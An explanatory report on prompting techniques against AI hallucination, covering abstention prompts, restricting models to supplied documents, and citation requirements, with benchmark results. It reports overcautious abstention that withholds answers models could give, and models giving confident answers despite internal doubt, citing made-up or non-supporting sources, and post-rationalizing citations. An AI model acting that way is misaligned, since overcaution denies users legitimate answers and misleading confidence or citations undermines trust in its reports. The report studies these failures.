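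Extra training in reasoning made two models worse at abstaining. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed about the same or got worse. Both models often invented details that were missing from the questions. They also expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which reasoning models partly detect that a problem can't be solved but still fail to abstain. A prompt may help in such cases, because the model has already detected that the problem can't be solved and only has to state this in its answer.

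Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing the situations in which a model should abstain increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models. Their prompt was more specific than Anthropic's sentence about being unsure, so the result doesn't show that a general permission to abstain would work as well. They call the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

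They also report that the prompt didn't significantly reduce precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. However, precision can hold steady even as a model withholds more correct answers. Suppose a prompt increases appropriate abstentions from 50 to 80 and mistaken ones from 5 to 8. Precision is 91% both times, but the model withholds three more answers it should have given.

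The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models can still be poor at abstaining. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a multiple-choice reading comprehension test in which researchers removed the correct option from some questions. Seven of the eight open-weight models still answered between 87% and 100% of those questions. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how often it did this. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had almost the same accuracy, but the shares of unanswerable questions they answered differed by 42 percentage points.

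### False details in medical questions

Sometimes the question itself contains an error. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to leading models, first with no guidance and then with a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate. According to Medical Economics (2025), the study used six models and 300 cases, and models hallucinated at rates of up to 83% without safeguards. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, senior author Eyal Klang describes the warning as "cutting those errors nearly in half."

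The effect on GPT-5 was larger. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one fabricated detail into otherwise standard clinical cases. Without a mitigation prompt, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. With the prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%.

Every test case contained a fake detail, so doubt was always appropriate, and a model that flagged every unfamiliar term would have done very well. In a hospital, many unfamiliar terms are real, and the tests don't measure how often a model given the warning would flag a genuine rare disease. The warning also differs from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's prompts for abstaining, which cover missing information, ambiguity and the model's uncertainty but don't warn that the facts in a question may be false.

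In a newer Mount Sinai study of 20 models, brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the models improved (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). The study measured how models responded to prepared clinical instructions, so it is evidence that a short reminder can change a model's decisions, but not that it reduces false statements.

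### How many right answers are lost?

The clearest evidence that permission to refuse can also reduce correct answers comes from *Dr. No* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images. On a dataset with both answerable and unanswerable questions, a system prompt telling the model when to refuse greatly improved results on the unanswerable ones, but accuracy on the answerable ones collapsed. On another dataset, the prompt improved the overall score, though the gain seemed to come from more caution in general. The paper calls this kind of prompting "a coarse global control" because it makes the model more cautious about every question, not just the ones it would get wrong. Results might differ for questions without images, but Google describes a similar problem when it warns that Gemini 3 can apply "do not guess" too broadly.

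In a multiple-choice test, permission to abstain can be an extra answer option. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* added a "none" option, and all 11 models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions. Across the models, the share answered fell from 17–100% to 10–56%. But ten of the 11 also abstained more often when one of the choices was correct.

A test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions to measure how often permission to abstain makes models decline questions they could answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models on two versions of the same Arctic science questions. One version includes the right answer among the options. The other replaces it with another wrong answer, so the model should abstain. A model that has only become more cautious will do better on the second version and worse on the first.

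The threshold shows whether losing some right answers is acceptable. Suppose a prompt stops a model from giving 100 answers, of which 30 would have been right and 70 wrong. Withholding them is an improvement if the threshold is above 0.3, the share that would have been right.

OpenAI's SimpleQA figures show that a model can give far fewer wrong answers while losing few right ones. Compared with o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Right answers made up only about 4% of the net reduction, so the newer model did better at any threshold above 0.04. But the two models were trained differently, and a prompt may not separate right answers from wrong ones nearly as well.

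In another method from Horokh and Rizzo's notes, a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this method reduced both hallucinations and accuracy. Models using it got a higher net score when the prompt stated the scoring rule and a lower one when it didn't.

### Where false-answer rates stand now

An abstention prompt can remove fewer false answers from a model that gives few to begin with. False-answer rates still differ widely between models in late 2026. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right, so its false-answer rate is at most 21%. The two Gemini 4 models with the lowest hallucination rate are at 4%. Artificial Analysis calculates that rate using only the questions a model didn't get right, so these two models' false-answer rate across all questions must be below 4%.

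On questions like these, an abstention prompt could remove fewer than 4 false answers per 100 from either Gemini 4 model, and it might easily remove more right answers than that. The prompt may help Fable 5.2 more. But a low false-answer rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, the strongest model answered 17% of the unanswerable questions about reading passages, 38% of those on graduate-level science and 54% of those on medical images. A developer who adds an abstention prompt to a medical product therefore needs false-answer rates for medical questions with and without the prompt.

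## Does telling the model to use only the supplied documents work?

Telling a model to use only the supplied documents makes it rely less on what it learned in training, but doesn't keep every unsupported claim out of the answer. It also makes the model fail to answer questions it would otherwise have gotten right, sometimes a few and sometimes most of them. And if a document is wrong, a model that follows the instruction will repeat the mistake.

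### The advice, with a privacy policy as an example

An instruction to abstain when unsure relies on the model's ability to judge its own memory. When the developer supplies documents, the model instead has to judge whether they contain the answer, which is easier. The advice is for developers to restrict the model to the supplied text, place long documents before the question, and have the model copy relevant passages word for word before it answers.

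Anthropic combines all three in a sample prompt for reviewing a company's privacy policy:

1. The developer gives Claude the role of a data protection officer, pastes in the policy between a pair of tags, and asks for a review under the GDPR and the CCPA, the privacy laws of the European Union and California.
2. Claude copies out the exact passages most relevant to those laws. If it finds none, it writes "No relevant quotes found."
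3. Claude analyzes the policy using the quotes, refers to each one by number, and bases the analysis on nothing else.

If the policy contains the sentence "We keep your data for as long as we need it," Claude could copy it as quote 1, then point out that quote 1 sets no time limit. A lawyer who doubts the point can find the sentence in the policy.

Anthropic says this works because quoting helps Claude focus on the relevant content and ignore the rest. A model's next word depends on all the text before it, and after step 2 that text ends with a short list of relevant passages instead of a long policy.

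Quoting first can also reveal that the document doesn't contain the answer. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, highlights an example from Anthropic's prompting tutorial in which the question is how many subscribers the company Matterport had on May 31, 2020. The prompt tells Claude to copy out the most relevant quote and consider whether it answers the question. Claude correctly finds that it doesn't.

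The privacy prompt has some weak points. If Claude overlooks a passage in step 2, the analysis in step 3 will lack it too. Quotes also can't show what a policy leaves out. The GDPR requires companies to tell people that they can complain to a regulator, but if the policy never mentions this, Claude has nothing to quote. The policy also doesn't contain the text of either law, so Claude has to use what it learned about them in training, despite the instruction to use only the quotes. A developer could fix this by adding the relevant articles to the prompt.

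### How strictly to word the restriction

OpenAI's "grounding_rules" prompt block for GPT-5.4 and Google's "strictly grounded assistant" prompt for Gemini 3 word the restriction very differently.

| | OpenAI's grounding_rules | Google's strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the answer may use | Supplied context and tool results | Facts directly mentioned in the context, without outside knowledge or common sense |
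| Inferences | Allowed, with a label | Forbidden |
| Sources that conflict | State the conflict and attribute each side | No rule |
| Too little support for an answer | Narrow the answer or say the claim can't be supported | Say the information isn't available unless the exact answer is in the text |
| Facts the text doesn't mention | Make no claim about them | Treat them as "completely untruthful" |

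The last row could matter when a hotel guest asks about a pool that the hotel's fact sheet doesn't mention. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should say it can't tell. Google's prompt has the model treat the claim that there is a pool as untrue but also report that the information isn't available, so the guest might get a firm "no" even if the hotel has a pool.

Google warns that simply telling Gemini 3 "do not infer" can stop it from doing basic arithmetic or combining passages. Its example of an ineffective prompt is "What was the profit? Do not infer." Google recommends instead telling the model to "perform calculations and logical deductions based strictly on the provided text" and to add no external information.

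Google intends the strict prompt, which bans inference, for contexts that aren't based on the real world, like the one about fictional crabs, where common sense would mislead the model. The ban could do harm in an ordinary product.

The router example in Google's general guide shows how a strict prompt could prevent a correct answer. The user's light is "yellow and blinking slowly," while the troubleshooting text has entries for "slowly pulsing yellow" and "fast blinking yellow." To pick the right entry, the model has to infer that slow blinking and slow pulsing mean the same thing. The model in Google's example picked the right entry when given the milder instruction "Respond with only the text provided." A model that took the strict prompt literally might reply that the information isn't available.

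OpenAI's rule avoids this problem by allowing labeled inferences.

### Where to put the documents

Anthropic recommends putting long documents above the question and says this improves performance across all its models. Its older page for the Claude 3 models, *Long context prompting tips*, claimed that putting the question at the end could improve responses "by up to 30% in tests," especially with several complex documents. That figure is a best case, and Anthropic didn't describe the tests or explain how it measured quality. The current guide doesn't include the figure.

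Google recommends the same order, with the source material before the task, and suggests putting prohibitions last because Gemini 3 may drop one that comes too early in a complex request. An instruction to use only the supplied documents is partly a prohibition, so in a long Gemini prompt it is safer at the end than in the opening line.

### Anthropic's experiments in 2023

Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes a test of quote-first prompting in enough detail for others to repeat it. Staff chose a government document published after Claude's training data ended, so Claude was unlikely to know its contents. They split it into sections and had Claude write multiple-choice questions about each. They kept the roughly 90% of questions that a small model, Claude Instant 1.2, could answer when given only the right section. Then they combined random sections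 into documents of roughly 70,000 to 95,000 tokens and asked the questions again.

Claude Instant answered more accurately in every head-to-head comparison when it first copied out relevant quotes from the document. Worked examples about other parts of the document also helped, but examples based on general knowledge did not. On the larger Claude 2, Anthropic tested only the plain prompt and the best combination, which was quotes plus several worked examples. The combination raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.1%, a 36% reduction in errors, though the examples may account for part of that gain.

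The gains came when the answer was at the beginning or in the middle of the document. When it was at the very end, the additions could lower accuracy, perhaps because the examples came between the passage and the question. Claude Instant also did worse the farther the passage was from the question, which gives some support for asking the question last. But every question had an answer in the document, so the experiment didn't test whether quoting helps a model detect a missing answer.

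A second experiment found a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, a December 2023 post, responds to a test by Gregory Kamradt, who hid a sentence in a long collection of essays about startups. The sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. When asked for the most fun thing to do in the city, Claude 2.1 often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer. Anthropic then started Claude's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and let Claude continue, which raised the score from 27% to 98%.

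The failures that Anthropic describes were unnecessary abstentions, so this change made Claude less cautious. Anthropic had trained the model not to answer from a document that lacked enough support, and believed that this made it less likely to use a sentence that looked out of place. Claude had no trouble with a sentence that belonged in the essays, about the sale of Viaweb to Yahoo. Some of that caution might be useful to a developer whose documents could contain planted text. Starting the reply by introducing a relevant sentence also makes it harder for Claude to then say that there isn't one, and Anthropic didn't report what happened on questions without an answer.

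Developers can no longer use this trick starting with Claude 4.6, because a request that ends with a partly written reply returns an error. They can still ask Claude to quote the relevant sentence first, which puts similar words at the start of the reply.

### How often models stay within the document

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, measures how well models keep to a document when told to. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had the top score, 83.6%, when Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with the same prompts but different judges, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

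Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. In one example, a user has read about window-washing robots and asks how they work and what they mean for window washers. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each response, and the score is the average of their verdicts. A response fails if it makes even one unsupported claim or answers too vaguely. For example, if a user asks why revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded but fails because it gives no reason.

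The table compares scores on this benchmark with scores on a separate set of factual questions that models answer from memory.

| Model | Grounding | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |

A model that is more accurate from memory isn't necessarily better at keeping to a supplied document (grounding). Gemini 3 Pro answered questions from memory far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored about the same on grounding. Newer models weren't always better at grounding either. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both scored below their predecessors.

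By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). So it failed on about one response in four, even though every prompt included the restriction. The share of unsupported claims would be much smaller, because a long response can contain dozens of claims and fail on one. GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 came out later and may do better.

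The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published figures imply that the human raters passed 252 responses and failed 68. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed only 33 of those 68. GPT-5 failed 46 of them, but it also failed 69 responses that the humans had passed. On average, the two judges passed about 70% of the responses, while the humans passed 79%, so the leaderboard may understate how often models stay grounded.

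FACTS Grounding can't measure how much restricting the model to the supplied documents helps, because every prompt includes that restriction. It also provides little evidence about the "do not infer" problem, since it avoids prompts that need math or logical reasoning.

### When a document conflicts with what the model knows

*MisleadQA* (2026) tests the restriction more directly by asking the same questions with and without it. The instruction tells models to answer only from documents that apply to the question and not to correct those documents with outside knowledge. It also tells them to abstain if no document applies or the documents conflict.

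| Documents supplied | Response the instruction calls for | Share giving that response without the instruction | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct one | Right answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| A correct one and one that doesn't apply | Right answer | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Only one that doesn't apply | Abstain | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| A correct one and a false one | Abstain | 1.7% | 44.5% |

The instruction had its largest effect when the only document didn't apply to the question. The share of responses choosing the wrong answer that the test was designed to elicit fell from 29% to 15%. But the share of right answers fell from 57% to 7%, because models could no longer answer from memory. The instruction removed about three and a half right answers for each wrong one. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good,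 or if the developer needs every answer to have a source.

The first row is more worrying because the instruction led to about 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions even when the correct document was available. *MisleadQA* can't identify the cause because the instruction changed several things at once.

When a correct document conflicted with a false one, models abstained less than half the time, even though they were instructed to. OpenAI's rule for conflicting sources is to describe the conflict and attribute each claim to its source, which would be more useful to someone who can check which source is right.

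Other studies test whether models follow a document or their training when the two conflict, and the results seem inconsistent. According to the research summarized in *FaithfulRAG* (2025), models tend to ignore the document, and the larger the conflict, the more likely they are to do so. But in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models followed a single conflicting document between 94% and 100% of the time.

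Differences in how researchers create the conflict may explain much of this. Some swap a name in a real passage, which can leave it incoherent and give the model a clue that something is wrong. In one earlier study, models followed fluent false passages, which lack this clue, 96% of the time. Models also tend to stick with what they learned in training when they see evidence for both sides. A model is therefore most likely to follow a mistaken company document when the document is well written and supplied alone.

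Telling a model which source to use doesn't fully control which one it uses. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on one type of task when the document contradicted what it had learned. When the researchers told models to rely only on their own knowledge, the documents still affected their answers. Changing the prompt can help, though. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models followed a passage more closely when the prompt asked for the opinion expressed in it, or included examples of answers based on false passages.

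### When the retrieved text isn't enough

Retrieval often returns passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied what models do with such passages. The paper calls a context sufficient if it has enough information to support a plausible answer. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend makes it sufficient.

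The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels matched human labels for 93% of 115 examples. In a sample from Musique, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient.

Models abstained less often when they had retrieved text:

| Model | Abstentions without retrieval | Abstentions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
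| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this was an improvement, because retrieval also increased the share of right answers. But when the context was insufficient, models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may make a model more confident. If so, a poor search result can be worse than none, because the model may give a false answer to a question it would otherwise have declined.

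These are 2024 models, but newer ones can still make this mistake. In *MisleadQA*, models without the restriction chose the wrong answer 29% of the time when the only document didn't apply, though that test uses documents meant to mislead.

A developer could have software block every answer for which the context is insufficient. This would block many correct answers, because the leading models were still right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Often they had learned the answer in training. Sometimes the question was yes-or-no, so a guess had a good chance of being right, or the context contained part of the answer and the model filled in the rest from training. In one such case, the question was which role an actress had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*, and the context named the actresses but not their roles.

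Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to predict which answers would be wrong. Software then withholds the riskiest answers, and the developer decides how many. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The method requires extra model calls and a set of questions with known answers, but it doesn't rely on the model to follow an instruction.

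Models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, in some cases because they failed to combine the facts or do the arithmetic. Better retrieval wouldn't fix those errors, and telling the model not to make inferences could make them worse.

### Wrong, outdated and missing sources

Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context requires only a plausible answer, so a sufficient context can still be wrong. If *MisleadQA* supplies one false document that applies to the question, its instruction requires the model to give the false answer. A model restricted to the museum's leaflet could even support the misprinted year with an exact quote and a citation.

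A developer can soften the restriction by telling the model to answer from the document but flag anything that seems mistaken. For the leaflet, the model would give 1923 and add that the building probably opened in 1932. This works only if the model has learned the right date, and a model that has learned a wrong one would flag a correct leaflet as a possible mistake.

Outdated documents are harder to notice because they were once correct. If a shop shortened its return period from 60 days to 30 last month but left the old policy in its document store, a model may accurately quote the outdated "60 days". Anthropic's format for long prompts helps a little, because it labels each document with its source and can include other details. Adding each policy's date would let the model choose the newer one when retrieval finds both. If the document store contains only the old policy, the shop has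 to update it.

When the supplied documents don't contain the answer, a model restricted to them should decline to answer, or search again if it has a search tool. Rewording the restriction can't supply an answer that isn't in any document the model can reach. If the same question goes unanswered every day, the shop using the model needs to write a page that answers it.

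## Do required citations make answers more accurate or only easier to check?

Requiring citations mainly makes answers easier to check. It may also make them somewhat more accurate, but the evidence for that is limited. In a 2026 test, adding a one-sentence citation instruction to a research agent raised the share of properly cited sentences by about five percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. In a 2026 audit, nearly all the links from leading models worked, but the linked page didn't clearly support between 23% and 61% of the claims.

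### Three ways a citation can fail

Suppose a visitor asks when a museum opened and who designed it. The museum's leaflet misprints the year as 1923 instead of 1932 and doesn't name an architect.

| Failure | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The model cites a history of the museum that nobody wrote | Software looks up the source or opens the link |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | The model names an architect and cites the leaflet | A person or another model reads the leaflet |
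| Supporting source that is wrong | The model answers "1923" and cites the leaflet | Someone compares the leaflet with another source |

Invented sources are the best-known citation failure, partly because of court filings that cited nonexistent cases. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that they are also relatively easy to spot. A dead link doesn't prove that a source was invented, though, because real pages move or close. Requiring citations wouldn't catch a year misprinted in the source, but the citation would show the reader where the year came from.

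### OpenAI's citation guide, step by step

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* explains how to build citations into a product. The developer first decides whether the model will cite whole documents, blocks such as paragraphs, or ranges of lines. OpenAI recommends blocks for most products, because a citation to an entire employee handbook doesn't help a reader find a specific rule, and line numbers are harder for the model to get right. A block also keeps some of the surrounding text. In OpenAI's sample handbook, one line allows three days of remote work a week and the next requires a manager's approval for more, so a citation to the first line alone would leave out the approval requirement.

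Next, the developer gives each block a stable identifier, such as "block1," and places it beside the text. OpenAI generally advises having the model cite a block by writing only its identifier, then letting software turn that into a highlighted passage on screen. Mixing the two tasks too early tends to cause formatting errors.

The developer then chooses a citation format. OpenAI recommends the word "cite" followed by the identifier, enclosed in special characters that ordinary text doesn't contain. This closely matches the markers used to train its models. OpenAI warns that an unfamiliar format leads to more citation errors, especially at low reasoning effort or on complex tasks, when the model has little reasoning to spare for formatting. A developer who wants footnotes can let the model use the familiar markers and convert them afterward. OpenAI gives no error rates for the different formats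 or units, so the size of these effects is unknown.

The prompt should also cover where citations go, how to cite several sources at once, and what to do when support is missing. OpenAI lists the last rule as necessary, but its sample prompts include instructions only for sources that disagree, not for claims that have no source. OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.4 do cover this case, requiring the model to narrow its answer or say that it can't support the claim. The omission could matter because a model that must cite everything and has no other option may attach whichever passage looks closest.

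One sample puts citations at the end of a paragraph, and another puts them at the end of the sentence they support. The second placement is better for checking, because a reader can't tell how many sentences a single citation at the end of a paragraph covers.

Finally, software extracts the identifiers from the answer and turns them into links. OpenAI supplies code for this, which skips any identifier containing unexpected characters but doesn't check that the source exists. If the prompt contained five blocks and the model cited "block9," the code would accept it. Developers therefore need to add code that checks each identifier against the list of supplied blocks. This catches every invented identifier, which an instruction such as "never invent new block IDs" can't guarantee, but it doesn't show whether a real block supports the sentence that cites it.

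### Drafting first and looking for quotes afterward

Anthropic suggests a different method in a sample prompt for a press release about a security product. Claude drafts the release from product briefs and market reports, then looks for a direct quote to support each claim. If it can't find one, it removes the claim and leaves empty square brackets in its place.

If the draft says that the product blocks 99% of attacks and no document gives that figure, Claude should remove the sentence. The brackets show an editor where to look for a source or rewrite the paragraph. This goes further than asking for citations, because it removes an unsupported claim rather than leaving it in the text with a weak source. Extracting quotes before answering instead limits the material Claude has to work with while it writes.

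With this method, Claude might remove a true claim that combines facts from two documents, because the claim may have no single supporting quote. Claude might also accept a quote that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim, and software that searches the document for the quote wouldn't detect this error. Anthropic doesn't report how many false or true claims the method removes.

### Source links built into the interface

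Anthropic also offers a Citations feature in its API, the interface through which a developer's software uses Claude. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for the feature, describes how it works:

1. The developer supplies documents and turns citations on.
2. Software splits PDFs and plain text into sentences. A developer who wants larger units can supply ready-made blocks instead.
3. Claude writes an answer and marks the passages that support each part of it.
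4. Software converts the marks into locations, such as page numbers, and copies the cited text from the document.

Software copies the cited text, so Claude can't misquote it. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, with examples for Claude Opus 4.8, describes the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents." Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim.

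The feature also doesn't guarantee that every claim has a citation. Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a cookbook recipe since updated for Claude Sonnet 4.6, includes an example in which a pet shop customer asks for a tracking number just after checking out. Claude's answer cites the shop's help page for the statement that the number will arrive by email when the order ships, but gives no citation for adding that the order probably hasn't shipped yet. That inference is sensible, but the customer has to notice that it has no source. According to the current documentation, a prompt that asks for only JSON, a format for structured data, may also produce few or no citations.

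The best-known figure for the feature comes from the chief executive of Endex, which makes a research agent for financial firms. In Anthropic's launch announcement (2025), he claims that the feature "reduced source hallucinations and formatting issues from 10% to 0%" and reports 20% more references per response. Neither he nor Anthropic says how many responses Endex checked or how. The 10% combines invented sources with formatting problems. The feature is designed to prevent both, so a fall to zero is plausible, but that drop doesn't show that Endex's answers became more accurate or that its sources supported its claims.

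Anthropic says its citation feature increases "recall accuracy by up to 15%" compared with most developers' own citation systems. This is a best case from an internal test, and the announcement doesn't describe the questions or the systems.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures that help interpret such claims. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, excluding sentences that need no source, such as a question to the user. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

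Suppose an answer has ten sentences that need a source, and their citations fully support seven. It has twelve citations, of which nine support their sentence. Then

citation recall = 7 ÷ 10 = 70%

citation precision = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%.

The other three sentences may have no citation, or citations that support only part of what they say. They could all be true.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If only one of the ten sentences had a good citation and the rest had none, precision would be 100% and recall 10%. If the model attached every available page to every sentence, recall could be high, but precision would be low. Some audits therefore combine the two into a score called F1, which for the original example is 2 × 0.70 × 0.75 ÷ (0.70 + 0.75), or about 72%.

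A source that supports only part of a sentence can still count as a good citation if the cited sources together support all of it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. One source covers only cardiovascular health and another only cholesterol, so both count as good citations.

Liu and colleagues write that "verifiability is not factuality." Both measures check only whether the cited source supports the answer, so an answer of "1923" that cites the leaflet scores 100% on each, whether or not the date is correct.

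### Audits of search products in 2023 and 2025

Liu and colleagues audited four products that answer questions with cited web pages: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They put 1,450 queries to each, and 34 people judged the responses. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that needed support (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity.

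People rated responses as more helpful when the citations were less precise. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest helpfulness rating, and YouChat was the reverse. The correlation was −0.96, but it is based on the averages of only four products. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying from sources explains this. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, which the sources supported but which didn't answer the question. A citation requirement could have the same side effect, because the safest way for a model to meet it is to stay close to its sources' wording.

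The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a simpler task in February 2025. It gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from a news article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. It used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for 1,600 queries in total, and chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%.

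Some tools cited sources that don't exist, and others cited the wrong source. Across 200 queries to Grok 3, 154 citations led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses cited made-up or broken URLs. DeepSeek attributed the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. The tools also rarely indicated uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signaled low confidence only 15 times.

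CJR notes that the test didn't reflect how most people use search tools and ran each query only once. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from accessing their sites. That may explain why a tool couldn't find an article, but not why it gave a wrong source instead of reporting that it couldn't find the article. All of these products have changed since, so the rates describe only the versions tested.

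### Citations added to an answer the model already had

A citation can be correct even if the source had no influence on the answer. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany. It answers "Berlin" from its training, then finds a document that supports the answer and cites it. They call this post-rationalization. The model might just as easily cite a document about Berlin's nightlife, which mentions the city but not that it is the capital.

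To test for this, they asked Cohere's Command R+, a model built for answering from retrieved documents, questions from a set of real Google searches. They took short phrases that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin," and added them without context to the end of other documents. Then they asked the questions again. When the same phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited a random document containing the planted phrase 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents that were relevant to the question but that the model hadn't cited before, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

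These figures come from one model in 2024, and they measure how easily a matching phrase attracted a citation, not how many of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalized. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, improved the method by adding a control and found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared a base model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding right answers. The agents post-rationalized about as often as the base model, one of them slightly more often. Training a model to find the right answer apparently doesn't teach it to cite the source it used.

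A correct citation is useful to a reader who checks it, whether or not the model relied on it. Post-rationalization, in which the model cites a source it didn't use to form its answer, is a bigger problem for whoever maintains the documents. If a shop changes its return period, the model may give the old period from memory and cite the new policy because the policy mentions returns.

In Anthropic's draft-first method, Claude looks for supporting quotes after it has written the answer, so the quotes don't show how it reached a claim. That is acceptable as long as the developer uses them only to decide which claims to keep.

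### Research agents in 2026

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web, read many pages and write long reports with citations. The system prompt set the citation format and a minimum amount of searching. Software extracted each claim and its citation and fetched the cited page. Another model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the 14 models.

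| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Broken links were much rarer than in the Tow Center's test, though the tasks were different. The usual failure was a link to a real, relevant page that didn't support the claim. This is harder to notice than a broken link, because a reader who sees a page on the right topic may not read further.

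Citations became less reliable when models could search more. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, such as searches, the cited page supported 79% of its claims, compared with 46% at a limit of ten and 17% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% at a limit of two to 58% at 150. The links still worked and the pages were relevant, so Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models lose track of which information came from which source as the material grows. The team varied the limit for only these two models.

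Their method probably makes some models look worse than they are. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which penalizes a model that puts one citation at the end of a paragraph, as one of OpenAI's sample prompts recommends. It also counts a claim as unsupported when the judge is uncertain. Other audits get different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 test based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These percentages aren't comparable, because each test uses different questions and rules for what counts as support.

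### Missing citations and unsupported claims

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines why sentences in research reports fail the recall test. It covers three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to a main agent, which assembles the final report. Sometimes nothing the agent had read supported the claim. In other cases the agent had read support for it, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the notes it relied on had no citation.

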